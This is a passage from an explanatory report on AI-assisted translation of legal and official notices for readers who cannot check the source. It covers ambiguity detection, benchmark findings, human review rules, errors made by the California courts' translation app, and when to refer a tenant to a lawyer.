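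The explanations were unusually misleading because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. But an assistant that explains its own translation also starts from a reading it has already chosen. The relative should look at the English and the translation before reading the explanation.

The format makes answers longer. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, people found freely worded answers far more useful than ones made only of extracts, so quoting every sentence would probably put the tenant off. The assistant can use the full format for the amount, the deadline and anything the tenant has to sign, and summarize the rest. None of these experiments tested any part of the format on people who couldn't read the source.

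### Which errors it catches

The automatic match catches invented or altered quotations, but it does not check the translation or the explanation. Finding most of the remaining errors requires someone who can read the English.

| Error | Automatic match | Relative who reads English |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a sentence about a late fee | Catches it | Catches it |
| The quotation has "thirteen days" for "three days" | Catches it | Catches it with the notice in hand |
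| The quotation is real, but the Spanish tells the tenant to cancel the lease | Misses it | Catches it |
| The quotation comes from the wrong subdivision of section 1161 | Misses it | May miss it |
| The assistant never mentions the payment plan | Misses it | Catches it only by reading the whole notice |

A program can help with the last error by listing the lines of the notice that the assistant hasn't quoted or summarized. Here it would list line 2, the offer of six payments.

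If the assistant misreads an amount in a photo, a program that checks the quoted passage against the assistant's own transcript will still find an exact match. The program should instead search text from separate character-recognition software, although glare could cause errors there too.

As with a match in a question table, the result needs careful wording, because the tenant could take a green tick to mean that the Spanish translation has been checked too. A label such as "These words appear in your notice. Nobody has checked the translation" is accurate and lets the tenant know what to ask the relative to check.

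## Detecting ambiguity and telling the reader about it

If the assistant translates "biweekly" as *cada dos semanas* ("every two weeks"), a relative who reads English could check the translation and find nothing wrong. But it leaves out the word's other meaning, twice a week, which the tenant needs to know about before signing.

### Four kinds of unclear wording

Sometimes a word has several senses but only one fits the context. When a workshop asks researchers to "submit your paper", "paper" has to mean an article. Most of the systems that Zouhar and colleagues tried on this sentence for the Last Translation Benchmark still used *Papier*, the German word for the material. This is an ordinary translation error. The assistant should choose the right sense without mentioning the others to the reader.

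A sentence is ambiguous when the context leaves two or more readings open. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a Chinese phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". If an insurer's letter offered to pay for it, a business owner might claim for every damaged machine under the first reading, but only for those that were completely damaged under the second. A single word can also be ambiguous, such as "biweekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks.

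A term can also be clear in the source but have no equivalent in the reader's language or legal system. "Unlawful detainer" is the California legal term for an eviction lawsuit, but a word-for-word Spanish translation sounds like an illegal arrest. The assistant should keep the English term, so that a tenant can recognize it on later papers, and explain it in Spanish.

A legal standard can be vague on purpose. A lease might require the tenant to report leaks "within a reasonable time", which has one meaning but no exact limit. An assistant translating this into Spanish should keep it just as vague, with *en un plazo razonable*. Changing it to "within 30 days" would invent a deadline. The assistant should also explain that the lease sets no number of days and suggest reporting a leak right away.

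These cases can overlap. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even people who agree that it means emotional harm can still disagree about borderline cases.

### How a translation hides a second reading

Languages differ in what a writer has to specify. The English command "Pay $1,800" is the same whether it addresses one tenant or a couple. In Spanish, the assistant has to choose between *pague*, for one person, and *paguen*, for several. The tenant sees a clear instruction and no sign that the English could mean either. Gender works similarly, as with the nurses in Czech and the Spanish *me maltrata*, which software translated as "he mistreats me".

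A translator has to render another phrase from Mo and colleagues in English as something like "a fully sealed package" or "all the sealed packages", and so must decide both whether the phrase's first word means "fully" or "all" and whether there is one package or more than one.

Word order and punctuation can also remove a possible meaning. The Last Translation Benchmark includes an old Latin prophecy to a soldier, *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*. With a pause after *redibis*, it means "You will go, you will return, you will never die in war." With the pause one word later, it means "You will go, you will never return, you will die in war." Zouhar and colleagues asked for a German translation that kept both meanings. Most models added commas and produced only the version in which the soldier comes home. The human translator left the commas out, which reads oddly in German but keeps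 both meanings.

An ambiguity sometimes carries over into the translation without any effort. Mo and colleagues note that an unclear Chinese pronoun can often become an equally unclear English one. The translation is then faithful, but the reader gets no warning and may settle on one meaning without noticing the other. For a lease or a court letter, the assistant has to point out the ambiguity.

Copying text unchanged into a translation can create an ambiguity. When an American court writes "3/4" for a hearing date, it means March 4, but a reader from Mexico would probably take it as April 3. The assistant should write the month as a word.

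### The argument against settling on one meaning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model giving only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. People do this too, but the researchers argue that models make the problem bigger. So many people consult the same few models that any tendency to choose one meaning spreads widely. Users also tend to treat a polished answer as final, whereas they might treat a friend's answer as one opinion. And when a court settles the meaning of a word, it usually gives reasons that others can challenge or appeal, but a chatbot's user can't challenge its answer this way.

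The paper sorts the harms into three levels. In the process of interpretation, people lose the chance to weigh the readings themselves and to build skills by doing so, and authority over meaning shifts from courts and the public to the companies that build the models. In the output, users don't see the other readings, borderline cases turn into a plain yes or no, and the model's value judgments look like neutral definitions. Across society, reuse can fix one interpretation in place, and different models can converge on it. Groups may stop understanding a shared term in compatible ways, and people may become less able to tolerate ambiguity.

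One of the paper's cases is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there is one correct answer for the model to find, whereas critics usually object that such answers are unreliable because they can change with the wording of the question.

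Their tax example is closer to the tenant's situation. The US tax agency has an online assistant that asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer can rely on the result and only later learn that courts disagree about it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. They consider this a concern only when it leads to one of these harms. They describe their contribution as "conceptual and diagnostic", and they don't measure how often models reduce an ambiguity to one interpretation or how much harm results.

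Much of the argument is about contested ideas such as fairness, where thinking through the alternatives is valuable in itself. The tenant gains nothing from reflecting on "biweekly", and the landlord presumably meant one thing by it. But the point about losing alternatives still applies, because the tenant can't ask the landlord about a reading they have never seen.

### How well models detect ambiguity

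Each example in the Last Translation Benchmark has one or more rules describing the mistake to avoid, and a translation passes only if it follows all of them. On 911 of the hardest text examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37% to 44% of the time, depending on which model did the checking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36% and Google Translate 1% to 4%. Most of these examples test other difficulties, such as metaphor and slang, so the scores don't measure only how well the systems handle ambiguity.

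In a follow-up test, Zouhar and colleagues showed language models the human-written rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 12.9%. Part of the increase came from human rules that contain the right word. Still, the models could mostly handle a difficulty once someone had described it, but were poor at finding it themselves. Quality estimation would not have helped, because one such score fell slightly, from 81.7 to 79.7, while the pass rate rose.

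Mo and colleagues assembled 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous, and asked 12 open models whether each one was ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%, and only two models beat the 58% they would have scored by always answering "no". When the models had to choose the more ambiguous of two sentences, they scored 51% to 56%, barely better than guessing.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat. The reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, showed three common failures. Sometimes the model found only one reading. Sometimes it called a sentence ambiguous for a bad reason, such as "scientific evidence" being a broad idea. Sometimes it found both readings but dismissed one, as with the damaged machinery, where it concluded that "all" was the more likely meaning and that the phrase was therefore unambiguous.

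The researchers also had models translate each sentence into English 50 times. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows how often each meaning appeared before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The remaining translations had other meanings or were too poor to count.

| Model | Cat protects owner, before | Cat protects owner, after | Protect the cat, before | Protect the cat, after |
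|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 0% | 86% | 100% |

After tuning, each of the four models gave the same meaning all 50 times, but two gave one meaning and two gave the other. Someone using only one of these models would have seen no hint of a second reading.

To measure this variation across the whole set, Mo and colleagues used semantic entropy, which groups the translations by meaning:

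> semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of (share of translations × log of that share)

Entropy is 0 when every translation means the same thing. With natural logarithms, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69 and a nine-to-one split gives 0.33. Every model had higher average entropy on ambiguous sentences than on comparable unambiguous ones. For the tuned models, however, the averages were close, at 0.31 to 0.50 for ambiguous sentences and 0.24 to 0.38 for the others, so a developer could not set a cutoff that reliably separated the two kinds.

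Comparing different models would have exposed the problem with the cat, but this doesn't always work. One sentence can mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting, and none of the eight models in the comparison ever produced the second meaning.

These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the sentences had no context, so a leading assistant reading a full Chinese lease may do better.

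### Whether assistants mention an ambiguity

A model that can detect an ambiguity may still not mention it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 English questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the models recognized 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 recognized only 15%.

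When the same models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often about the clear questions (5.4%), so its requests didn't indicate that a question was ambiguous.

Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia reduced how often they asked for clarification on ambiguous questions to between 0% and 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. A photo of the notice could have a similar effect, although with the notice the ambiguity is in the document, and the tenant's question may be clear. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may ask more often.

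People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models in a task where one partner gives building instructions to the other. The people nearly always acted on the meaning they assumed. One builder made a mistake after an ambiguous instruction, corrected it and then asked "like that?" When a model was given the phrase "the previous one", it immediately asked which of two things was meant. A wrong guess can matter more in translation, because a tenant who signs a document based on it may not be able to undo the signature as a builder can redo a step.

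An assistant can also avoid asking a clarifying question by giving every reading of the request with its own answer. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. Given a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should give one answer that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to the thrillers.

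Prompting alone worked less well than training. On database requests like this one, the best prompted model, with 235 billion parameters, found all the valid readings for only 18% of ambiguous requests, while the trained model, with 4 billion, found them all for 74%. On questions about short passages, the figures were 50% for prompting and 61% for training. Generating many separate answers didn't recover the missing readings either, which fits the results in Chinese.

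The trained model also listed readings that weren't there. On the clear questions about passages, only about 41% of its answers matched the correct one. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, listing extra readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one, because users can quickly reject a reading they didn't intend. That works for someone who wrote the request, but the tenant didn't write the notice and can't tell a real second reading from an invented one. The assistant therefore has to filter out more of the invented readings before it replies.

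### What professional translators do

Translators have conventions for this. AUSIT's *Best Practices for the Translation of Official and Legal Documents* (2022), from the Australian translators' institute, recommends explaining a problem in a footnote with the label "Translator's note", in square brackets so that nobody mistakes it for part of the document. There is no separate rule for a sentence with two readings, but a note suits one well. For "biweekly", it could be: [Translator's note: the English word can mean "twice a week" or "every two weeks".]

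Under the guidance, translators often keep the original term beside the translation when it has no exact equivalent. For example, they put the original name of a degree in square brackets below the translated name and leave the authorities to decide which Australian qualification it matches. An assistant does the same when it writes "unlawful detainer" beside its Spanish explanation, but unlike a translator, it also has to explain what such a case involves, because the tenant needs to know.

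AUSIT also tells translators to mark errors in the source with "[sic]" rather than correct them. If the landlord had written six payments of $350, which come to $2,100, the assistant should keep $350 in the translation and point out that the total doesn't match the $1,800 in the first sentence. AUSIT recommends writing the month of a date in words to avoid ambiguity, which would solve the problem with "3/4".

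Translators also ask colleagues and clients about unclear text. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020) describes experienced translators getting help from colleagues with text that seems ambiguous. In the association's post *To ask or not to ask that is the question*, a translator argues that failing to ask the client is more likely to look unprofessional than asking. The post lists possible causes of unclear text, including a missing word, a typing error and deliberate ambiguity, which can be hard to reproduce in another language. According to FutureLearn, an online course provider, under the code of conduct of the ITI, a British translators' association, translators notify the client of errors, omissions or imprecise language in the source.

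A translator's client often wrote the text or knows who did. A tenant who asks an assistant to translate a landlord's notice didn't write it but can contact the landlord, so the assistant should help the tenant ask what an ambiguous passage means.

### A test of materiality

An ambiguity is material if its readings would lead the reader to act differently. An assistant can apply this test in four steps:

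1. Write out the possible readings of each passage that sets an amount, a date, a duty or a choice.
2. For each reading, write what the reader would have to do and by when. If the actions are the same, translate the passage without a warning.
3. If the actions differ, look for context that rules out all but one reading. This could be elsewhere in the document, in the law or in something the reader knows.
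4. If more than one reading remains, report them all, with what each would mean for the reader and who can settle the question.

The developer should have the model generate the readings in a separate request. Su and Cardie's results suggest that a model is much more likely to recognize an ambiguity when asked about it than to mention one while answering. Zouhar and colleagues' results suggest that the request should describe the difficulty as precisely as possible. For official letters, the developer could give the model a list of common problems, such as words for how often something happens, dates written in numerals, and conditions that might apply to one item or several.

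In the third step, the assistant should drop a reading only if something contradicts it, not just because it is less common. Otherwise it will make the same mistake Qwen3-32B made with the damaged machinery. A court's location is enough to settle how to read "3/4", but even if most landlords use "biweekly" to mean every two weeks, this one may not.

The context may also be in the image, such as a table of payment dates beside the text, but models don't always use it. *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026) tested translations of English captions into Chinese in which only the picture could settle an ambiguity. Qwen3.5-27B, the better of two recent models tested, resolved every marked ambiguity in only 46% of cases. Photo captions are very different from official letters, but the result suggests asking the model whether anything else on the page settles the ambiguity.

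The table applies the test to the notice.

| Wording | Possible readings | Would the tenant act differently? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | One tenant, or several | Not if the tenant lives alone | Writes *pague*, and asks if there may be another tenant |
| "Quit" | Leave; other senses don't fit | No | Writes *desaloje* without a warning |
| "Biweekly" | Twice a week, or every two weeks | Yes, if the tenant wants the payment plan | Reports both readings |

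Whether an ambiguity matters can depend on the reader's plans. A tenant who can pay the full $1,800 by Wednesday doesn't need to know what "biweekly" means. The assistant usually won't know the tenant's plans at first, so it should assume the tenant may take any option in the notice.

### Too many flags

One objection to pointing out ambiguity is that readers don't want a list of possible meanings. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) describes a commercial translation program that let users mark the structure of a sentence or choose between alternative translations. They rarely did either, and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when it was imperfect. Needless warnings also make readers more likely to ignore later ones.

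An assistant that reported everything it considered ambiguous would give the reader many false warnings. In Su and Cardie's test without extra passages, GPT-4.1 recognized about 76% of the ambiguous questions but also called 52% of the clear ones ambiguous. If it did the same with a lease of 100 sentences, five of them ambiguous, it would flag about four of the five, along with about 49 clear sentences. The tenant would have to go through about 53 warnings to find the four real ones.

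The materiality test should remove most of these, because few sentences in a lease have two readings that call for different actions. It also changes what the assistant asks. Logovista's users had to make choices about grammar and wording, while the tenant would get a question about how much they must pay each week. It seems likely that readers handle such questions better, but no experiment has tested this yet.

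Under this test, the tenant never hears about an ambiguity that the assistant wrongly judges immaterial. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest controls that let users switch between a best guess and the alternatives. Such a control could make the omitted readings available without showing them to everyone. But a tenant who doesn't suspect a problem probably won't use it, so the assistant should report an ambiguity when it can't tell whether the ambiguity is material.

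### "Biweekly" in the tenant's notice

The two readings of "biweekly" lead to very different plans.

| Reading | Length of the plan | Cost per week | Due in the first two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two payments a week | About 3 weeks | $600 | $1,200 |
| One payment every two weeks | About 12 weeks | $150 | $300 |

The last column assumes the first payment is due on the day the plan starts. The notice doesn't give that date, so the tenant needs to ask about it too.

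A tenant who expects to pay every two weeks could be late within days of signing if the landlord meant twice a week. A tenant who makes the opposite mistake might turn down a plan they could have afforded. Asking takes only one message, and even if the assistant is 90% sure that the landlord means every two weeks, one in ten tenants who signed on that basis would owe four times as much per week as they had planned.

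The assistant could therefore tell the tenant, in Spanish:

> I'd wait to sign the payment plan until your landlord confirms in writing what "biweekly" means in the notice. It can mean two payments a week ($600 a week for about 3 weeks) or one payment every two weeks ($300 every two weeks for about 12 weeks), and I can't tell which one your landlord means.

It should then offer a message in English, with a Spanish version so that the tenant knows what they are sending:

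> Before I sign the payment plan, please write down the date and amount of each of the six payments, with the month in words. Does "biweekly" mean two payments every week or one payment every two weeks?

The tenant is sending this message and knows what they want to ask. The dates are the most useful part, because an answer of only "yes, biweekly" leaves the schedule unclear. A list of six dates is also easy to translate, and a bilingual relative can check it in seconds. A written answer gives the tenant evidence if the landlord later claims that a payment was late. The dates should also go into the plan before the tenant signs it.

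A tenant who can afford $600 a week could offer to pay that, which would probably keep them on time under either reading. Few people who can't pay $1,800 at once will be able to afford $600 a week.

The notice doesn't offer extra time for questions, so the assistant should suggest sending the message the same day and repeat next to the draft that the tenant has until the end of Wednesday to pay the $1,800.

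## When to send the reader to a person

The tenant can ask the landlord what "biweekly" means, but should get advice on whether to sign from someone on their own side who can read the notice and knows California law. The assistant has to decide when its doubt is serious enough to send the tenant to such a person, and what to tell them in the meantime.

### How people divide the work

When professionals handle a notice like this one, a translator puts it into Spanish and a lawyer advises the tenant. Rule 2.890 of the California Rules of Court keeps these jobs separate for court interpreters, who must interpret without embellishing, omitting or editing, and must not give legal advice or recommend a particular lawyer. They must also tell the court if they doubt that they can do an assignment competently.

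For important documents, a second linguist often compares the translation with the source text before anyone uses it. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires this check by someone other than the translator.

Involving several people takes longer and costs more than asking an assistant, but each person can catch the others' mistakes. A lawyer who received a translation telling a tenant to "cancel the lease" within three days would find the demand odd and ask to see the English.

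A lawyer also looks for what the notice leaves out. Section 1161 requires a notice about unpaid rent to give the name, telephone number and address of the person to pay. The tenant's notice gives none of these, and the omission could be a defense if the landlord goes to court. A translator would not mention it, because the translation is accurate. An assistant that both translates and explains the notice should mention it, but might not if the tenant only asks what the notice says.

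When one assistant does everything, a tenant loses both the second reader and a lawyer who did not write the translation. A tenant can complain to the state bar about a lawyer, and a court can replace an interpreter, but no licensing body supervises a chatbot. A developer can restore some independence by having a different model review the translation, but still nobody is professionally answerable for the advice.

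### Asking the reader to say it back

Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood them. They ask the patient to say in their own words what they will do at home, instead of asking "Do you understand?" If the answer is wrong, they explain again in a different way and ask again.

A simple "yes" is poor evidence of understanding. The nanny in Robertson and Díaz's study missed the message about the cashew allergy, then said they had understood everything. Teach-back could also have identified the people in the London trial who missed the intent of the cancer treatment.

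The assistant can do the same by asking the tenant, "What are you going to do about this notice, and by when?" Suppose the tenant answers that they will mail a check on Wednesday. They have understood the deadline, but the check might arrive after it. The assistant would not have learned this by asking whether the explanation was clear.

Teach-back has a weakness here that it doesn't have in a clinic. A nurse knows what the instructions should be, so she can recognize a wrong answer. The assistant can only compare the tenant's answer with its own explanation. If it has wrongly told the tenant that the deadline is Thursday, a tenant who repeats "Thursday" passes the test. Teach-back can reveal that the tenant misunderstood the explanation, but someone who can read the notice still has to check it for translation errors.

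### When the rules require a human reviewer

US health care has the most specific rule on this, set by regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Hospital discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

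The rule dates from 2024, and legal aid organizations still relied on it in California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts*, a letter dated August 19, 2026. The letter doesn't show how strictly the rule is enforced. The rule binds only the hospital, clinic or insurer. If a patient photographs an English instruction sheet at home and asks an assistant to translate it, nobody has to review the translation, although the text and the danger are the same.

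Other bodies have adopted similar policies, and the letter cites several of them. A 2024 settlement between the Justice Department and a Colorado school district defines translation as the work of a human translator and excludes software such as Google Translate. Another agreement bars Fort Bend County, Texas, from relying solely on automatic translation for written materials. The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, takes a similar view in *Navigating AI in court translation*, which calls regular review by certified translators and interpreters essential.

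In July 2025, the Justice Department also encouraged federal agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with people who have limited English. This was part of its guidance for carrying out President Trump's order making English the official language. According to the letter, a December 2025 federal guide for agencies buying translation services said they should not use machine translation without qualified human review. Agencies can follow both documents by having a machine write the first draft and paying a qualified person to check it, though that saves less money than the July guidance might suggest.

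### The dispute in California's courts

California's courts tested translation without that check, using an app called CA Courts Translator at clerks' windows, self-help centers and information desks. The app turned speech or typing into text and translated it in more than 130 languages. It used Google's standard translation engine for every language except Spanish, for which it had a customized one.

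The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, saw the app as a way to widen access. Its *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2025) shows why. In March 2025, California had 1,856 certified and registered court interpreters, 32% of whom were over 65. The state had 6.4 million residents with limited English, or about 3,400 for each interpreter. Those residents spoke more than 200 languages, but the interpreters covered only 114 spoken languages and American Sign Language.

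The Judicial Council of California also set limits on the app. An NCSC presentation in its *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025) says that staff should use it only for short, simple exchanges and only when no other language service is reasonably available. In focus groups with five courts, staff agreed that the app worked well for such exchanges and should not be used for complex ones. Everyone said it helped them serve people in real time when no bilingual colleague was there.

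In August 2026, 35 organizations asked the Council to suspend automated translation, as the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026) announced. They had obtained records of conversations through public records requests and had qualified translators look at them. The letter of August 19 gives these examples, among others:

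| What the person meant | What the app produced |
|---|---|
| I have a DUI (a drunk-driving case) | I have an IUD (a contraceptive device) |
| A plea of "no contest" | "There is no competition", in Spanish |
| I do not have so much money, in Punjabi | I have so much money |
| I'm afraid he, she or they might do something to me | I'll be scared if you do something to me |

In the most quoted example, someone couldn't pay a $700 fine, and a clerk was apparently explaining a form that asks a judge to reduce the amount. The app transcribed the clerk's words incorrectly and produced Spanish for "Sting the judge to reduce a fever." Most people would notice the error, but they would still leave without knowing what the form was for.

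The Punjabi error is more dangerous because it makes sense. A clerk who reads "I have so much money" has no reason to mention a fee reduction.

In another exchange, someone typed *diguay*, a phonetic spelling of "DUI", to explain why they couldn't get a driver's license for three months. The app left the word untranslated, and the clerk offered more time to produce the license, apparently without realizing that the person couldn't get one. A Spanish interpreter who said the word aloud would probably have recognized it.

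These examples don't give an error rate, because the organizations chose them from a much larger set of records. The harm described in the letter is usually inferred from the conversation, since nobody traced what happened to the people afterwards. Several errors began with speech recognition, which isn't needed for a photographed notice. A current assistant that can see the whole conversation might handle "no contest" better than the app did.

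But the favorable evidence is weak too. NCSC's survey of the 28 participating courts had 15 respondents from 11 of them, and both the survey and the focus groups covered court employees. Clerks who speak only English can't check the translation in either direction, so they could have missed the most important errors even in conversations they accurately reported as smooth.

The records also show people using the app for restraining orders, pleas and a license problem linked to an earlier case, which are not short, simple matters. A clerk often can't know at the start of a conversation whether it will stay simple. The Council's limits would have required the clerk to notice when it became more complicated and find an interpreter partway through.

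A Spanish expert reviewed the app's Spanish conversations to improve the app, but this did not help anyone who had already left the counter. According to the letter, the other languages had no such review.

The organizations want a qualified person to approve machine translations before they reach a court user. This is a modest demand for a form that thousands of people will read, because it needs only one review. In a live conversation at a counter, the reviewer would have to approve every sentence and could just as easily interpret. The requirement would therefore rule out most live use of such an app, and it would most affect people who have no interpreter available.

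The courts had already stopped using the app in April 2026, and by the time of the letter the Judicial Council of California had invited bids to replace it with a "next-generation voice translator" for courts across the state. In a second August statement, California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), the organizations asked for an investigation before the Council signed any new contract.

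In October, the Council canceled the statewide plan and said the service must first be reviewed for accuracy and efficiency, according to Sleap's *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the Council will accept the demand for human approval. Other courts are going ahead with similar tools. The Massachusetts Trial Court plans to use translation software for brief conversations with court users, according to its *DDP NOI Machine Translation Software Subscription*.

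### An imperfect translation today

The best argument for the app is that a good translation can arrive too late, as professional translations of discharge instructions often do. A flawless Spanish version of the notice helps the tenant very little if it arrives on Thursday, after the deadline to pay.

This argument assumes that the human alternative is slow or missing, which isn't always true. San Diego's court used the app only about once a month in its civil business office, because the clerks preferred an interpreting service they could reach immediately by telephone. According to Sleap, they also found that the app worked poorly with people who spoke quickly.

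The argument is much stronger for less common languages. Seven of the 30 languages that California's courts interpret most often are now indigenous, such as Mam and Mixteco. Some speakers need relay interpreting, in which one interpreter works between the indigenous language and Spanish and another between Spanish and English, and this is hard to arrange at short notice. Interpreters are hardest to find for these languages, and the assistant is also likely to be least reliable in them.

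An assistant can avoid part of this dilemma by translating the notice now and recommending a human check in the same reply. The tenant gets an imperfect translation today and can start looking for a better one.

### A letter that a daughter checked

Many people already ask an assistant for a translation and a relative to check it. For example, in *AA v SOSHD*, the British asylum appeal mentioned earlier, a witness had written a letter in Arabic to confirm that the person appealing was a member of the Muslim Brotherhood. At the hearing, the witness first said that his daughter had translated the letter into English.

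The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer, of the kind chatbots add to their answers, to adapt it to a formal affidavit format. When asked about this, the witness said that ChatGPT had translated the letter and that his daughter had checked that the English meant the same as his Arabic.

Lee quotes the tribunal's decision of October 5, 2026, in which the judge called it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing. Because there had been some human involvement, the government's representative did not argue that the AI translation reduced the weight the evidence deserved. The tribunal didn't have to decide how much such a check is worth, so the case is no precedent for accepting every letter a relative has looked over.

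This case shows the limits of an informal check. The stray sentence had no counterpart in the Arabic, so a line-by-line comparison should have found it. The daughter may have read for the general meaning, as most people would, whereas a professional reviewer also looks for additions and omissions. A relative would do better with a specific request, such as "Please check these three sentences, and tell me if the translation adds anything."

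The case also suggests that people should say when they have used an assistant. The letter's origin came out only because ChatGPT had left a trace in it. A tenant who shows a translation to a lawyer should bring the English notice too and say that nobody has checked the Spanish.

### When a referral is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what an error would cost with what it costs to ask a person:

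> Refer when: chance of error × loss from the error > cost of the referral

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the tenant $10,000 in moving expenses, higher rent and lost belongings, and an hour with a lawyer costs $200. The expected loss equals the lawyer's fee when the chance of error is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%, so the assistant needs to be at least 98% sure before it answers alone. If it is only 85% sure, the expected loss is $1,500, and the lawyer is easily worth the fee.

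The rule works better when applied to each question separately than to the whole notice. The table uses the same $10,000 and $200, with invented chances of error.

| Question | Chance of error | Expected loss | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the notice demand? | 0.5% | $50 | Answers alone |
| Which day is the last to pay, if the day of receipt is unknown? | 15% | $1,500 | Asks the tenant when the notice came |
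| Which day is the last to pay, if the notice came on Friday? | 4% | $400 | Answers, and suggests a check |
| How often are the six payments due? | 10% | $1,000 | Helps the tenant ask the landlord |
| Is the notice valid, and should the tenant sign? | Unknown | Unknown | Refers the tenant to a lawyer |

The tenant or the landlord can settle two of these doubts for free, so those don't need a lawyer at first. The doubt in the last row does, however well the assistant has translated the notice, because the answer depends on facts the tenant may not think to mention, such as a partial payment last month or a broken heater. Without those facts, the assistant can't give a sensible probability.

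A threshold of 98% is also hard to verify. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time would still get 150 statements in a row right about 5% of the time. So a developer would need to test roughly 150 statements of the same kind and find no errors to have good evidence that the assistant meets the threshold. Even the 100 clean Spanish translations from Carreras Tartak and colleagues would not be enough. For most questions about legal consequences, no such test exists, so it is safer to assume that the assistant is below 98%.

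Free legal aid might take the tenant only an hour on the phone. If that hour is worth $20, the threshold rises to 99.8%, and the assistant should refer almost every question. But legal aid offices can't see everyone, so a developer who counts only the tenant's time will send too many people, and each needless referral makes someone else wait.

On the other hand, spending $200 on a lawyer can hurt a tenant who is behind on the rent. If they have scraped together exactly $1,800, they will no longer have enough to pay the landlord. The assistant should therefore look for free help first and mention the cost whenever it suggests a paid consultation.

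### What delay does to the calculation

The simple rule assumes that the person is always right and answers immediately. A fuller version allows for both problems:

> Refer when: (chance of error now − chance of error after the referral) × loss > cost of the referral + expected cost of waiting

Suppose the assistant has a 15% chance of being wrong, and seeing a lawyer would cut the tenant's chance of acting on a wrong answer to 3%. The referral then saves an average of 12% of $10,000, or $1,200, which leaves $1,000 after the $200 fee. Waiting for the lawyer is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 10% chance of losing the $10,000. With a week to spare, the added risk is probably below 10%. If the first appointment is on Wednesday afternoon, it might not be.

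The tenant usually doesn't have to choose, though, because the assistant can give its best answer, say what is uncertain about it, and suggest a person who can check it. The fuller rule then matters only for steps the tenant can't take back, such as signing the plan or moving out, which can often wait a day even when the payment can't.

The assistant should also consider office hours. If the tenant writes on Friday evening, most legal aid offices won't open until Monday, which leaves three working days. It helps to say so and to suggest calling first thing on Monday, because a tenant who thinks there is plenty of time may wait until Wednesday.

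If a parent can't tell from the translation of a hospital's instructions whether a child should have one dose or two, the assistant should tell the parent to call the hospital and ask for an interpreter before giving the medicine. If the child seems seriously ill, the assistant should tell the parent to call emergency services, however confident it is in the translation.

### Readers with no one to turn to

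Referrals can fail when an office offers no help in the reader's language. California Rural Legal Assistance and other organizations describe court self-help centers that tell people to bring their own interpreters. San Benito County does this on its website, and staff in Santa Barbara County do it with Mixteco speakers. At the Pasadena courthouse, staff routinely turn people away when no bilingual colleague is in. In Yuba County, an office gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English restraining-order packet and told her to fill it in with Google Translate.

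Telling the reader to "contact your court's self-help center" could therefore send them on a wasted trip. The assistant should suggest calling first to ask whether an interpreter is available, and give the reader an English sentence to say or show. "I speak Mixteco. Please call a telephone interpreter" may work better than a general request for help because, according to the letter, staff often don't use the telephone services they already have.

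Relatives are the usual substitute, and for a simple notice a bilingual cousin may be enough. The letter warns that relying on relatives raises problems of accuracy, confidentiality and coercion. In a case of domestic violence, the relative who offers to translate might be the abuser or might talk to the abuser. The assistant should consider what the document is about before suggesting a relative. It should also avoid suggesting that a child translate a frightening diagnosis or an eviction notice.

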